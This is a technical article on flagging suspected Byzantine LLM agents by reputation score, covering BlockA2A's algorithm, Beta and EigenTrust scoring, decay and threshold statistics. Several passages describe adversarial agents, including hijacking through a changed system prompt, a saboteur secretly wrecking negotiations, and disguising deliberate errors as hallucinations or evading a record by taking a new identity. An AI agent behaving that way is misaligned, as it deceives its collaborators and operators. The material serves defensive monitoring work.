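# Flagging suspected Byzantine agents by reputation score: thresholds, evidence and on-chain alerts

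## Byzantine agents, reputation scores and the flagging procedure

Reputation-based flagging is a method for finding unreliable agents in a system where many software agents work together. The agents are mostly programs built on large language models (LLMs). They plan, call tools and hand tasks to one another, often between companies, so no single operator can inspect all of them. Each agent has a score that summarizes its past behavior. When the score drops below a set threshold, the system flags the agent as suspect, gathers the supporting records and alerts whoever is in charge of security.

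Some designs write that alert to a blockchain. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) describes a blockchain as a shared ledger of signed transactions, grouped into blocks. Each block links to the one before it, so tampering can be detected, and many computers hold copies. This is useful for flagging because the agents' owners may not trust any single owner to keep the list of suspects.

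### Terms

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) introduced the term "Byzantine" through a story about generals of the Byzantine army camped around an enemy city, who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. The traitors represent computer components that send conflicting information to different parts of a system, and the practical concern behind the story was ordinary malfunction. A *Byzantine agent* is therefore an agent that departs from its agreed behaviour in any way, through malice, compromise or fault.

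Usage of "Byzantine" varies. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on teams of LLM agents, reserves the word for an agent that gives inconsistent or nonsensical answers, and rates such an agent easier to detect than a persuasive one. The wide sense suits flagging better, because a score built from task results records failures but not the motives behind them. Every LLM agent gets some tasks wrong, however, so "agreed behaviour" has to include a tolerated error rate. An agent that errs at about that rate is honest, and one that errs far more often is Byzantine, even if nobody means any harm.

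A *reputation score* summarises an agent's recorded behaviour as a number that others use to predict how the agent will behave. The *threshold*, τ, is the score below which the system flags an agent. A *flag* is a recorded statement of suspicion. A penalty, such as cutting off the agent's access, is a separate decision that someone else may make.

A *hash* is a short digest that a fixed procedure computes from data of almost any size. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different digest, so anyone who holds a file's digest can check later that the file is unaltered, though not that its contents were ever true. A *digital signature* is a mark that the holder of a secret private key attaches to data and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A signature proves access to the private key, as Yaga and colleagues put it, so a thief who copies the key can produce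 signatures as valid as the owner's.

A *decentralised identifier*, or DID, is a text string such as did:example:123 that leads to a document containing, among other things, public keys. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026), a specification from the web standards body W3C, lets a DID's controller prove control of it without anyone's permission. It also lets one entity hold as many DIDs as it needs. This helps privacy but complicates reputation scoring, because a score attaches to one identifier and the party behind it may have others.

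Last, a *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain that runs when someone calls it. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in the glossary entry *Smart contract* as a program that must produce the same result on every computer running it, with that result recorded on the blockchain.

### Fault, compromise and malice from the outside

The main difficulty in flagging a Byzantine agent is that conflicting messages can reveal a fault without revealing who is responsible. In Lamport's story, a commander and two lieutenants exchange messages. Lieutenant 1 gets the order "attack" from the commander, then hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander ordered a retreat. Lieutenant 1 would see the same two messages whether Lieutenant 2 was lying or the commander was a traitor who sent each lieutenant a different order. From this, Lamport and colleagues argued that, with ordinary messages,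 no method lets three generals cope with even one traitor, and that in general more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal. Unforgeable signed messages remove this limit, since a commander who signs two contradictory orders can be identified as the traitor. But a signature shows only who sent a message, so it cannot explain why an agent signed a wrong answer.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) divides Byzantine agents into faulty ones, which follow the protocol but make mistakes through limited ability or uncertainty, and adversarial ones, which act arbitrarily. In its threat model, other agents cannot tell the two apart, and faulty agents are only temporarily Byzantine because they may correct themselves after seeing better answers.

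Asking the agents how confident they are makes the problem worse. In one of Lee's experiments, seven agents discussed 30 commonsense questions, and a single adversary always reported full confidence. With an earlier method that relies on self-reported confidence, and with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy fell from 69% to 14% over the discussion. When each agent scored its neighbours' answers itself and could discard the worst, accuracy began and ended at 69.5%. The sample is small, but the gap is very large. A reputation system's input therefore has to come from whoever received the work.

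An agent may also misbehave because it has been compromised, in which case its owner is innocent. *TAMAS* models a compromised agent by changing only its system prompt, the standing instructions that an LLM receives before any task. The agent keeps its model and tools, and in a deployed system it would normally keep its DID and keys too, so its partners would still receive correctly signed messages from an identity with a good record. The first outward sign might be a run of bad results, which a botched software update could also cause.

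Ten copies of a conventional program should return the same output for the same input, so a copy that disagrees with the rest is broken. This test mostly doesn't work for LLM agents, because two honest agents can answer the same request differently. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes this the central objection to applying classical Byzantine fault tolerance, the family of methods that descends from Lamport's paper, to LLM agents. According to the survey, those methods assume deterministic, verifiable behaviour, while LLM agents' outputs vary randomly, their reasoning is opaque, and they are liable to go bad gradually.

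The objection about randomness is sound. The survey is less convincing where it describes classical methods as relying on threshold-based detection. Lamport's algorithms never identify a traitor. They assume an upper limit on the number of traitors and arrange the voting so that the traitors cannot stop the loyal participants from agreeing. Flagging is harder because it tries to identify the traitors.

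Many existing systems do not try to flag Byzantine agents. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), most multi-agent LLM frameworks assume that errors are unintentional hallucinations. That assumption is often correct, but it lets an attacker pass off deliberate errors as hallucinations.

It is hard to work out which agent caused a failure, even when nobody is attacking. Suppose one agent looks up a price and returns last year's figure, a second multiplies it correctly by the quantity, and a third writes the wrong total into a report. The failure becomes visible at the third agent, which did nothing wrong. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) look for what they call the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run, and for the agent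 that took it. They describe two patterns that obscure this error. Errors pass from agent to agent and surface later as misleading symptoms, and agents get stuck repeating an unresolved step.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, could find the decisive error by reading transcripts from a benchmark of failed runs. The models named the right agent in 57% to 82% of cases and the right step in 25% to 52%. The step was harder to find in the longer transcripts, which averaged 29 steps, than in the shorter ones, which averaged 9. A reputation system that relied on one of these models to assign blame would therefore blame the wrong agent for 18% to 43% of failures.

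It may be possible to attribute failures more accurately. Zheng and colleagues found that the internal activations of small open models contained more information about the failing step than the models' answers did. But more accurate attribution would still not establish an agent's motive.

### BlockA2A and its flagging algorithm

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlockA2A*, published a procedure that runs from score to alert. The work comes from Tsinghua University and calls itself a position paper under active development. It describes a security framework that developers can add to existing systems of agents, including those that use Google's Agent2Agent message protocol, and it has three layers:

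- The identity layer gives each agent a DID. The blockchain holds the DID, a hash of the agent's DID document and a marker for whether the identity is still valid. The document itself sits elsewhere, for instance on IPFS, a decentralised file store.
- The ledger layer keeps the history of tasks. When a task starts, its initiator writes to the blockchain a hash covering the participants, the description and the time. At each milestone the agents involved sign jointly, and a smart contract updates the task's status. Full inputs and outputs stay off the chain.
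- The smart contract layer holds the rules: one type of contract controls access to resources, another fixes the order of steps in a workflow, and a third, the Agent Governance Contract, manages each agent's identity and capabilities from registration to revocation.

The Defense Orchestration Engine sits on top of these and is a set of modules that monitor for trouble and respond to it. Its Monitoring Service follows events on the blockchain and the agents' recorded interactions. The Reputation Scoring Module scores each agent on its history of successes and failures in interactions, performance in joint validation, and compliance with the contracts' rules. It uses a Bayesian model in which older events count for less, and stores the score on the blockchain next to the agent's DID. An Alerting and Logging Module sends warnings, and a Forensic Analysis Interface lets investigators reconstruct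 events afterwards.

The flagging procedure is the first of the engine's three countermeasures, Algorithm 1, the "Byzantine Agent Flagging Process". (The others halt a task when the hash of received data does not match the one on record, and revoke an agent's permissions during an attack.) Its inputs are the agents' reputation scores and a predefined threshold τ. It has four steps:

1. Find the agents whose score is below τ.
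2. Collect evidence of suspicious behaviour by those agents, from the on-chain task records and the off-chain task data.
3. Update each agent's governance contract to show that it is suspicious.
4. Generate an on-chain alert with the agent's DID, a timestamp and a reason, and supply the off-chain evidence to the security team.

The procedure sensibly starts with a numerical test that takes little computation, so the search through task data, which takes more, covers only the few agents the test picks out. People then receive the result. The two kinds of record in step 2 complement each other, since the on-chain entries show that a task took place, who took part and which milestones they signed, while the off-chain data shows what the agents did. The engine's Anomaly Detection Module also looks for unusual timing and message patterns and attaches a confidence score to each alert. Algorithm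 1 does not use the module's output, so agents come under suspicion on their reputation score alone.

The algorithm gathers evidence only after it suspects an agent, and it attaches that evidence to the flag without weighing it. Even if the task records are spotless, or show that another agent caused the failures, the algorithm still marks the suspected agent as suspicious and publishes the alert.

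Zou and colleagues also leave open most of what an operator would have to decide. They give no value for τ and no method for choosing one. A value alone would hardly be useful, because they publish no formula for the score, and without one an operator cannot tell how many failures it takes to reach a threshold of, say, 0.6. They also don't define "evidence of suspicious behaviour" by specifying how many bad tasks would be enough, or whether an outsider must be able to check them without trusting the engine.

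The flagging procedure also has no step that lets the agent's owner see the evidence, answer it or appeal to have the flag removed. The paper lists dispute resolution among the functions of the contract that records tasks, but none of its fourteen protocols explains how a dispute would be resolved.

Step 3 also has a gap, because the governance contract in the paper's formal definition has only three states, Created, Active and Revoked, and none for "suspicious". An implementer has to add one or use the existing functions. Revoking the identity is permanent, which is far too strong for a suspicion. Recording the mark as an update to the agent's capabilities would need signatures from a quorum of authorised controllers, so the engine could not act alone. Implementing step 3 therefore requires deciding who has the authority to mark an agent as suspicious.

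The paper offers little evidence that flagging works. It argues case by case that the engine would counter various attacks, and it reports that the whole flagging procedure took 135 milliseconds on a local test network, but it doesn't report how many flagged agents were actually Byzantine. BlockA2A's lead authors have since moved on to a design that needs no blockchain, described in *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Algorithm 1 is still useful as an outline because each part it leaves unspecified is a separate problem with its own literature.

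### An example system

A numerical example illustrates those problems. A system has 1,000 agents, of which 990 are honest and 10 are Byzantine. Honest agents fail 10% of their tasks, and Byzantine agents fail 50%, whether they are saboteurs, hijacked or just badly configured. These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and the wide gap between them makes Byzantine agents easier to detect.

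If every agent does one task, the 990 honest agents produce about 99 failures (10%) and the 10 Byzantine agents about 5 (50%). A Byzantine agent is five times as likely to fail, but honest agents are so much more numerous that fewer than one in twenty failures comes from a Byzantine agent. Over 20 tasks, an honest agent should fail about twice and a Byzantine agent about ten times, which makes them easier to tell apart. A score therefore has to add up many results before anyone compares it with τ.

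The example assumes that failure rates stay constant, that tasks are independent, and that every failure is recorded against the agent that caused it. Zheng's results cast doubt on the last assumption. If a judge assigns blame correctly 80% of the time, close to the best figure those models reached, about 21 of the 104 failures are recorded against the wrong agent. If these are spread evenly across all agents, the effect is small. Honest agents still show about 10% failures, and the Byzantine agents show about 42% instead of 50%.

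Misplaced blame can concentrate on certain agents, because errors tend to surface downstream. Suppose all 21 misattributed failures are recorded against 50 honest agents that deliver final answers. Those agents show about 0.5 recorded failures per task, while the ten Byzantine agents, with a fifth of their failures blamed on others, show 0.4. Any threshold low enough to flag the Byzantine agents would also flag these 50 honest ones.

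## Building the reputation score

Several formulas from older reputation systems could fill the gap in BlockA2A. Most need only a line or two of arithmetic, but choosing their inputs is harder.

### What counts as an observation

The most direct evidence about an agent is a checked task outcome, such as code that passes its tests. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang et al., 2025) scores agents on completion rate, timeliness, resources contributed and the consistency of the records they submit. The agents sign those records themselves, and the paper acknowledges that a signed record can still be false.

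An outcome is also only as reliable as the check behind it. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a framework for marketplaces where agents bid for programming work. It ranks checks from weakest to strongest as static analysis, which inspects code without running it, automated tests, and adversarial review by an expert. It would record the strength of the check with each result. Even so, agents can overfit to a known test suite and pass it without real competence, experts disagree, and automated tools raise false alarms. When several agents share a task, even a correct verdict on the result can count against the wrong agent, as Zheng's experiments showed.

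One way to score agents without a checker is to give several of them the same question and raise an agent's score when its answer matches the group's. This duplicates work and suits only questions with one right answer. It also counts against an agent that is alone in being right. Agreement between agents that run on the same model is weaker evidence, because they may share its mistakes. *MiniRep* (2026), a reputation system for agents that debate an answer before settling on one, limits the influence of groups with the same underlying model for a similar reason.

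Client ratings can cover things that no test measures, such as whether a report was useful. But people rate strategically or not at all, and they can also buy or fake ratings. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* reports that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated, which suggests that users returned praise and retaliated for criticism.

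The remaining source is a language model that reads the record of an interaction and grades the participants. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested this in a series of 20 negotiations among five LLM agents, one of which had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each negotiation, the honest agents read the public transcript and updated a score for every counterpart using one of three methods: judging freely, filling in a fixed rubric, or counting good and bad acts and letting a program do the arithmetic. The researchers counted a detection whenever an honest agent scored the saboteur strictly below every other counterpart.

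The best method depended on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, free judgement detected the saboteur in about 98% of assessments and the rubric in 74% to 77%. With Grok 4.1 Fast, the rubric reached 96% to 97%, while free judgement ranged from 75% to 89%. Counting acts detected the saboteur in roughly 90% to 95% of assessments with both models, so it is the safer choice for an operator who doesn't know which method suits their model.

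However, ranking the saboteur last is easier than flagging it. When the agents counted acts, the saboteur's average score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to everyone's starting score of 0.5, because the agents reported little negative evidence about it. The honest agents rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. A threshold high enough to flag the saboteur reliably would therefore also flag every newcomer. With the rubric, Gemini's distrust ratings instead fell mostly on honest agents that bargained hard.

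### Counting agreement with the group

The simplest score comes from sensor networks, where many cheap devices report on the same thing, for example whether a radio channel is in use. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, sets out the method. In each of m rounds, every sensor sends a 0 or a 1 to a fusion centre, the computer that combines the reports. The centre makes a provisional decision for each round by a vote. Then it gives sensor i the score

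Γᵢ = the number of rounds, out of m, in which sensor i's report matched the provisional decision.

The centre discards every sensor whose Γᵢ is below a threshold η and votes again with the rest. This is the simplest form of flagging by threshold, with η corresponding to τ. Kallas describes a version for radio networks, based on majority voting, in which the chance of isolating an attacker could exceed 95% when attackers made up less than 40% of the network. It almost never isolated honest devices.

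The method fails when most of the sensors are Byzantine. Suppose 100 sensors each read the channel correctly 90% of the time, and the Byzantine ones always report the opposite of what they read. With 40 Byzantine sensors, an average round has 58 correct reports and 42 wrong ones, so the vote is nearly always right. Over 20 rounds, an honest sensor matches the decision about 18 times and a Byzantine one about twice, so a threshold of η = 10 removes the Byzantine sensors. With 60 Byzantine sensors, an average round has 42 correct reports and 58 wrong ones, so the vote is nearly always wrong. Honest sensors then match it only about twice in 20 rounds, and the same threshold removes all of them and keeps the Byzantine ones.

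More rounds only make the wrong result more certain. Kallas cites an analysis of very large networks in which the fusion centre goes "blind" at 50% Byzantine sensors, so its decisions are no better than coin flips. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Protocols for Cognitive Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) cites a result by Anand and colleagues that no reputation-based method of combining the reports gains anything above a certain share of attackers.

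If the fusion centre knows what honest reports should look like statistically, it can compare sensors with that pattern instead of with the majority, and isolate those that deviate even when most sensors are Byzantine. But Kallas points out that this fails when the false reports have the same statistics as the true ones. In the example above, if the channel is busy half the time, honest and inverted reports both contain about as many ones as zeros.

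When LLM agents are scored by agreement, their scores depend on the majority within the voting group. Ten Byzantine agents are 1% of a population of 1,000, but a majority in any group of up to 19 agents that includes all ten. An operator who scores this way therefore needs to control who joins which group or mix in some tasks with known answers.

### The Beta score

Where task outcomes are available, the standard choice is the Beta score. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed it for online commerce, and many recent agent systems use it. For an agent with r successes and s failures, it is

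score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The formula comes from treating each task as a toss of a biased coin, with an unknown probability p that the agent succeeds. Before any evidence, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After r successes and s failures, Bayes' rule turns this assumption into a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value of p is. The score is the mean of that curve, which is also the probability that the next task succeeds. Seven successes and one failure give 8/10, or 0.8.

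The added 1 and 2 act like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. They give a newcomer a score of 0.5 and limit the effect of a single result, so one failure lowers a newcomer's score to 0.33 instead of zero. In the example system from the previous section, after 20 tasks, an honest agent with 18 successes scores 0.86 and a Byzantine agent with 10 successes scores 0.5.

Jøsang and Ismail let a rater split an observation, so a partly satisfactory job might add 0.5 to r and 0.5 to s. They also let valuable transactions count for more, so that trivial ones don't dominate the rating.

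The score alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. An agent with no record scores 0.5, and so does an agent with 100 successes and 100 failures. The first agent's reliability is unknown, while the second is as unreliable as the example's Byzantine agents. A system that stores only the score loses this difference, so r and s are worth storing.

### Giving old results less weight

The Beta model assumes that an agent's probability of success never changes, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out. A compromised agent breaks that assumption. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks without a failure, then an attacker takes it over and it fails every task. Its score at the takeover is 101/102, or about 0.99. The score falls below 0.5 only when failures outnumber successes, which takes 101 failures in a row.

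Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Each time a result arrives, the system multiplies both old totals by λ and then adds the new result:

- after a success, r becomes λr + 1 and s becomes λs
- after a failure, r becomes λr and s becomes λs + 1

With λ = 0.9, the latest result counts fully, the one before it counts 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to at most 10. After a long clean record, then, r is about 10, s is 0 and the score is 11/12, or 0.92. After k straight failures r has shrunk to 10 × 0.9ᵏ, and s has grown by the same amount, so the score is

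(10 × 0.9ᵏ + 1) / 12.

Six failures bring it to 0.53 and the seventh to 0.48. The hijacked agent falls below 0.5 after 7 failures instead of 101.

The drawback is that the score rests on less evidence. With λ = 0.9, the record never holds more than ten tasks' worth of evidence, however long the agent has worked, and the score always stays between 1/12 and 11/12. The score is also noisier. The table compares several settings for an honest agent that fails 10% of its tasks. The spread is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the score from its average.

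| Forgetting factor λ | Maximum weight of evidence | Straight failures that take a clean record below 0.5 | Average score of an honest agent | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no decay), after 100 tasks | 100 and growing | 101 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| 0.99, long record | 100 | 69 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 0.95, long record | 20 | 14 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 0.9, long record | 10 | 7 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

Without decay, the spread keeps shrinking as the agent does more work. With decay it levels off, so an honest agent's score still dips occasionally after years of service. The example's Byzantine agents, which succeed half the time, have an average score of 0.5 in every row, but after 100 tasks the spread is 0.10 with λ = 0.9 and 0.05 without decay. Decay therefore brings the two groups' averages closer together and widens the spread of scores in each group, which leads to more errors at any cut-off between the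 averages.

The right amount of decay depends on how fast agents can change. A low λ suits an operator who worries mostly about hijacking, but detecting agents that have always been slightly bad requires a long memory, because it takes many observations to separate a 15% failure rate from a 10% one. Running both a fast and a slow score adds little overhead, since each needs only two stored totals.

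The *exponential moving average* is an even simpler way to favour recent results. It keeps a single number T and updates it with each new grade z, which also lies between 0 and 1:

new T = λT + (1 − λ)z.

Sarker and colleagues used this rule with λ = 0.7 for the rubric and free-judgement methods, so two grades of zero lower a perfect score to 0.49. The moving average is closely related to the decayed Beta score. After a long record with λ = 0.9, the Beta score equals (10T + 1)/12, where T is the moving average of the same results. The Beta score is pulled slightly towards 0.5 because its two imaginary observations never decay.

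The two rules differ more if the system applies decay by calendar time instead of per task. An idle agent's Beta score then drifts back to 0.5, whether its record was good or bad, while a moving average that updates only on new grades does not change. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, applies decay so that stale reputation does not confer permanent authority. The drift has a drawback for flagging, because a suspect agent could recover just by waiting.

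### Weighting ratings by the rater's standing

Most agents deal directly with only a few others, so a useful score has to draw on other agents' reports, and some of those reporters may be Byzantine. Jøsang and Ismail therefore discount each report according to the reporter's own record. Suppose agent A has had eight good dealings with B and no bad ones, and B reports ten successes by C. Their formula counts those ten as four. If A had had 100 good dealings with B, the ten would count as about nine, and if A had never dealt with B, they would count as zero.

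*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to LLM agents. Each agent keeps its own Beta record of its peers and adds other agents' reports with less weight, so that they can adjust its first-hand experience but not outweigh it.

EigenTrust takes the principle further and computes everyone's standing at once. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, in which some participants (peers) passed off fake files as real ones. It works in three steps:

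1. Each peer i subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with peer j from its satisfactory ones, and replaces any negative result with zero.
2. It divides these numbers by their total, so that its trust in all other peers adds up to 1. The share that i gives to j is cᵢⱼ.
3. The system repeatedly updates every peer's global score t, by the rule: new tⱼ = (1 − a) × (c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + … + cₙⱼtₙ) + a × pⱼ.

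The sum in step 3 adds up the trust that other peers place in j, weighting each peer's opinion by its current score. The last term uses the weights pⱼ to give a fixed share a of all trust to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. Without this term, a group of malicious peers that gave high ratings only to one another could accumulate trust and keep it. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

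In simulations where independent malicious peers made up as much as 70% of the network, EigenTrust cut fake files to around 10% of downloads, most of them due to mistakes by good peers. So a system with a trusted anchor can keep working under a Byzantine majority that would make a simple agreement count fail. But this result assumes correctly computed scores. In the distributed version, several peers compute each score and settle differences by majority vote, and Kamvar and colleagues note that a colluding group of over 40% of the network could sway those votes.

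EigenTrust scores are nevertheless a poor fit for a fixed τ. They add up to 1 across the network, so the average among 1,000 agents is 0.001, and it drops to 0.0005 when another 1,000 join, even if nobody's behaviour changes. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying trust values are only relative. Rounding negative values up to zero in step 1 also erases information that flagging needs. If agent A has had five bad dealings with D and none with E, A gives both a score of zero.

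EigenTrust is more useful for weighting each rater's opinion, with a different score compared against τ. *Deliberative Curation* similarly uses an agent's Beta and EigenTrust scores to set its voting weight, and its Beta score and number of interactions to set its privilege tier.

### DRF's reward and penalty rule

*DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a reputation rule designed for LLM agents. An evaluator model inside each agent marks every other agent's solution from 0 to 100. The framework then averages the marks, weighting each marker in proportion to e (about 2.72) raised to the power of its reputation. Since reputations lie between 0 and 1, the most trusted marker counts at most 2.7 times as much as the least trusted, so the weighting is a weak filter against dishonest marking.

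The average mark, w, then changes the agent's reputation r. Each task has a pass mark. An agent that reaches it gains, and one that misses it loses:

- pass: r becomes r + 0.1 × w × (1 − r)
- fail: r becomes r − 0.1 × w × r

Every agent starts with a reputation of 0.5. For reputations to stay between 0 and 1, w must also be between 0 and 1. Under the reward rule, better work earns more, and gains shrink as reputation approaches 1. An agent that always gets 0.9 needs 18 rounds to climb from 0.5 to above 0.9.

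The penalty rule is backwards as printed. Lou and colleagues write that a lower mark should cause a greater loss of reputation, but their formula multiplies the loss by the mark. Suppose the pass mark is 0.6 and each agent has a reputation of 0.5. An agent with a mark of 0.55 loses 0.0275, while one that gets 0.05 for a near-nonsense answer loses 0.0025, and one with a mark of zero loses nothing.

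Replacing w with 1 − w in the penalty gives the behaviour that Lou and colleagues describe. This makes a large difference to flagging. An agent with a reputation of 0.9 that starts getting marks of 0.1 falls below 0.5 after 59 bad rounds under the printed rule, but after 7 under the corrected one. It is unclear from the experiments which rule the software used, because strong agents' reputations rose and weak agents' fell across 30 coding problems, which would happen under either rule.

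Those experiments also show that such a score can't separate malicious agents from honest but less capable ones. Lou and colleagues used the same "low ability" instruction to simulate both incompetent and malicious agents, and the reputations of honest, medium-ability agents went up and down. DRF's threshold of 0.9 works in the opposite direction from τ, because agents above it count as trustworthy and skip further reputation checks. The system could therefore miss an agent hijacked after it passes the threshold.

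### Separate scores for separate kinds of task

All these rules assume that one success is much like another. Chishti and colleagues give an example where that is false. One agent has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, confirmed by automated tests, and ten security tasks checked only by automated scanners. A newer agent has done 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, with the audits checked by experts. A client needs an audit of a smart contract that handles $10 million. If all tasks are pooled, the first agent's Beta score is at least 0.90, however its ten security tasks went, and the newer agent's is 0.86, so the client would pick an agent whose security work no expert has checked. If each kind of task has its own score and only expert-checked audits count, the newer agent scores 0.83 for audits and the first agent has the neutral 0.5.

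Pooling can also hide a Byzantine agent. Suppose an agent has 190 successes in 200 translations, then moves on to security audits and fails eight of the first ten. Its pooled Beta score is still 0.91, but its score for audits alone is 0.25. An honest agent can also look Byzantine if it takes only hard jobs. If every agent fails 40% of those jobs, the honest agent scores about 0.59 after 20 tasks, not far above the 0.5 of the example's Byzantine agents. A fairer test would compare each agent with others that do the same kind of work.

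Chishti and colleagues therefore propose a separate "reputation card" for each type of work, with results weighted by how recent they are and how strong the check was. *TrustFlow* (2026) replaces the single number with a vector, a list of numbers that can represent expertise in several domains, and *DART* (2026) keeps a list of skills separate from the reliability score. The drawback is that each score rests on less evidence. An agent with 200 tasks across ten types averages only 20 results per card, and some cards will be nearly empty. A reasonable compromise is to group tasks broadly, by the skill they need and the damage a failure would do, and to split a group only when agents' success rates within it clearly differ.

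### Starting scores

A newcomer has no record, so its score depends entirely on the designer's assumption. The Beta score, DRF and Sarker's experiments all start at 0.5, which means that if the flagging threshold τ is 0.6, the system flags every agent on arrival.

One fix is to change the imaginary observations. In a population where honest agents succeed 90% of the time and almost everyone is honest, 0.9 is a better first guess than 0.5. The formula (r + 1.8)/(r + s + 2) starts at 0.9 and still uses two imaginary observations, but one failure drops a newcomer to 0.6 and a second to 0.45. With ten imaginary observations, (r + 9)/(r + s + 10), the score also starts at 0.9, but it takes six straight failures to fall below 0.6. Using more imaginary observations protects honest newcomers from bad luck, but it also gives Byzantine newcomers more time before their scores fall.

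A generous starting score also encourages agents to abandon a bad record and return under a new identifier. EigenTrust avoids this by starting newcomers at zero, following its design rule that they should get no advantage. But a peer with a score of zero might never get a chance to prove itself, so the simulated network picked a zero-score peer 10% of the time. Kamvar and colleagues chose that figure from experience, to balance giving newcomers a chance against the risk of malicious peers uploading fakes.

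Chishti and colleagues list other ways to admit newcomers, who could post a larger deposit that they lose if they perform badly, work only on sandboxed tasks where failures do no harm, or complete a set of demonstration tasks. They leave the best balance as an open question. Demonstration tasks are especially useful for flagging because the operator already knows the right answers and can record the first 10 or 20 results without relying on anyone's rating.

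Another option is to treat "unknown" as a separate status. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a platform where agents rate the tools and services they use. Cairn combines a time-decayed Beta score with confidence shrinkage, a correction that keeps a handful of ratings from producing an extreme score. More simply, a flagging system can compare an agent's score with τ only after a minimum number of checked tasks, and limit the agent's access until then.

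## Setting the threshold

Like any statistical test, a reputation threshold relies on incomplete evidence, so it flags some honest agents after a run of bad luck and misses some Byzantine agents after a run of good luck. An operator who knows roughly how often each kind of agent fails can estimate both error rates before flagging anyone.

### False positives and precision

In the example system, honest agents fail 10% of their tasks and Byzantine agents fail 50%. Suppose the operator checks each agent's Beta score after 20 tasks and flags those below τ = 0.7. Five failures give a score of 16/22, or 0.73, and six give 15/22, or 0.68, so the operator flags every agent with six or more failures.

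The chance that an agent with failure rate p fails exactly k of its 20 tasks is

C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tasks go wrong. For an honest agent, the chances of zero to five failures are 12.2%, 27.0%, 28.5%, 19.0%, 9.0% and 3.2%. They add up to 98.9%, which leaves about 1.1% for six or more. For a Byzantine agent, the same six chances add up to only 2.1%, so the rule catches about 98% of them.

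Even with those low error rates, slightly more than half of the flagged agents are honest, because the system has 990 honest agents and only 10 Byzantine ones. The rule flags about 11 honest agents (1.1% of 990) and about 10 Byzantine agents (98% of 10), so its precision is about 47%.

Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. A Byzantine agent is about 87 times as likely as an honest one to be flagged, but honest agents are 99 times as numerous. The same rule would have a precision of 91% if 100 of the 1,000 agents were Byzantine, and 8% if only one was. Even with accurate measurements of the two error rates, an operator can't calculate the precision without knowing how many agents are Byzantine.

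Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the problem for computer security, using the example of a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision drops to 58%. If it catches every intrusion but raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%. So when targets are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision far more than catching the last few targets.

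Axelsson also cites studies of industrial control rooms suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. The rule in the example is wrong slightly more often than that. The evidence is indirect, because nobody at the time had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

Detectors built on language models have the same problem. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested a small local model that inspected agents' messages. The model caught about five of every six attacks and flagged about one in nine harmless messages. If one message in 100 were an attack, only 7% of the messages it flagged would be attacks.

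### Choosing τ by the cost of each error

A stricter or looser τ trades one error for the other. The table shows the trade for 20 tasks.

| Failures needed for a flag | Matching τ | Byzantine agents flagged (of 10) | Honest agents flagged (of 990) | Precision | Best choice if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 10.0 | 132 | 7% | 1,900 to 17,000 wrong flags |
| 5 | 0.75 | 9.9 | 43 | 19% | 210 to 1,900 wrong flags |
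| 6 | 0.70 | 9.8 | 11 | 47% | 24 to 210 wrong flags |
| 7 | 0.65 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 80% | 2.6 to 24 wrong flags |
| 8 | 0.60 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 95% | 0.3 to 2.6 wrong flags |

The last column comes from a standard rule of decision theory, which Kallas sets out for sensors. The *likelihood ratio* of a record is the chance that a Byzantine agent would produce it, divided by the chance that an honest agent would. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, an operator should flag an agent when

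likelihood ratio > (honest agents ÷ Byzantine agents) × (cost of a wrong flag ÷ cost of a miss).

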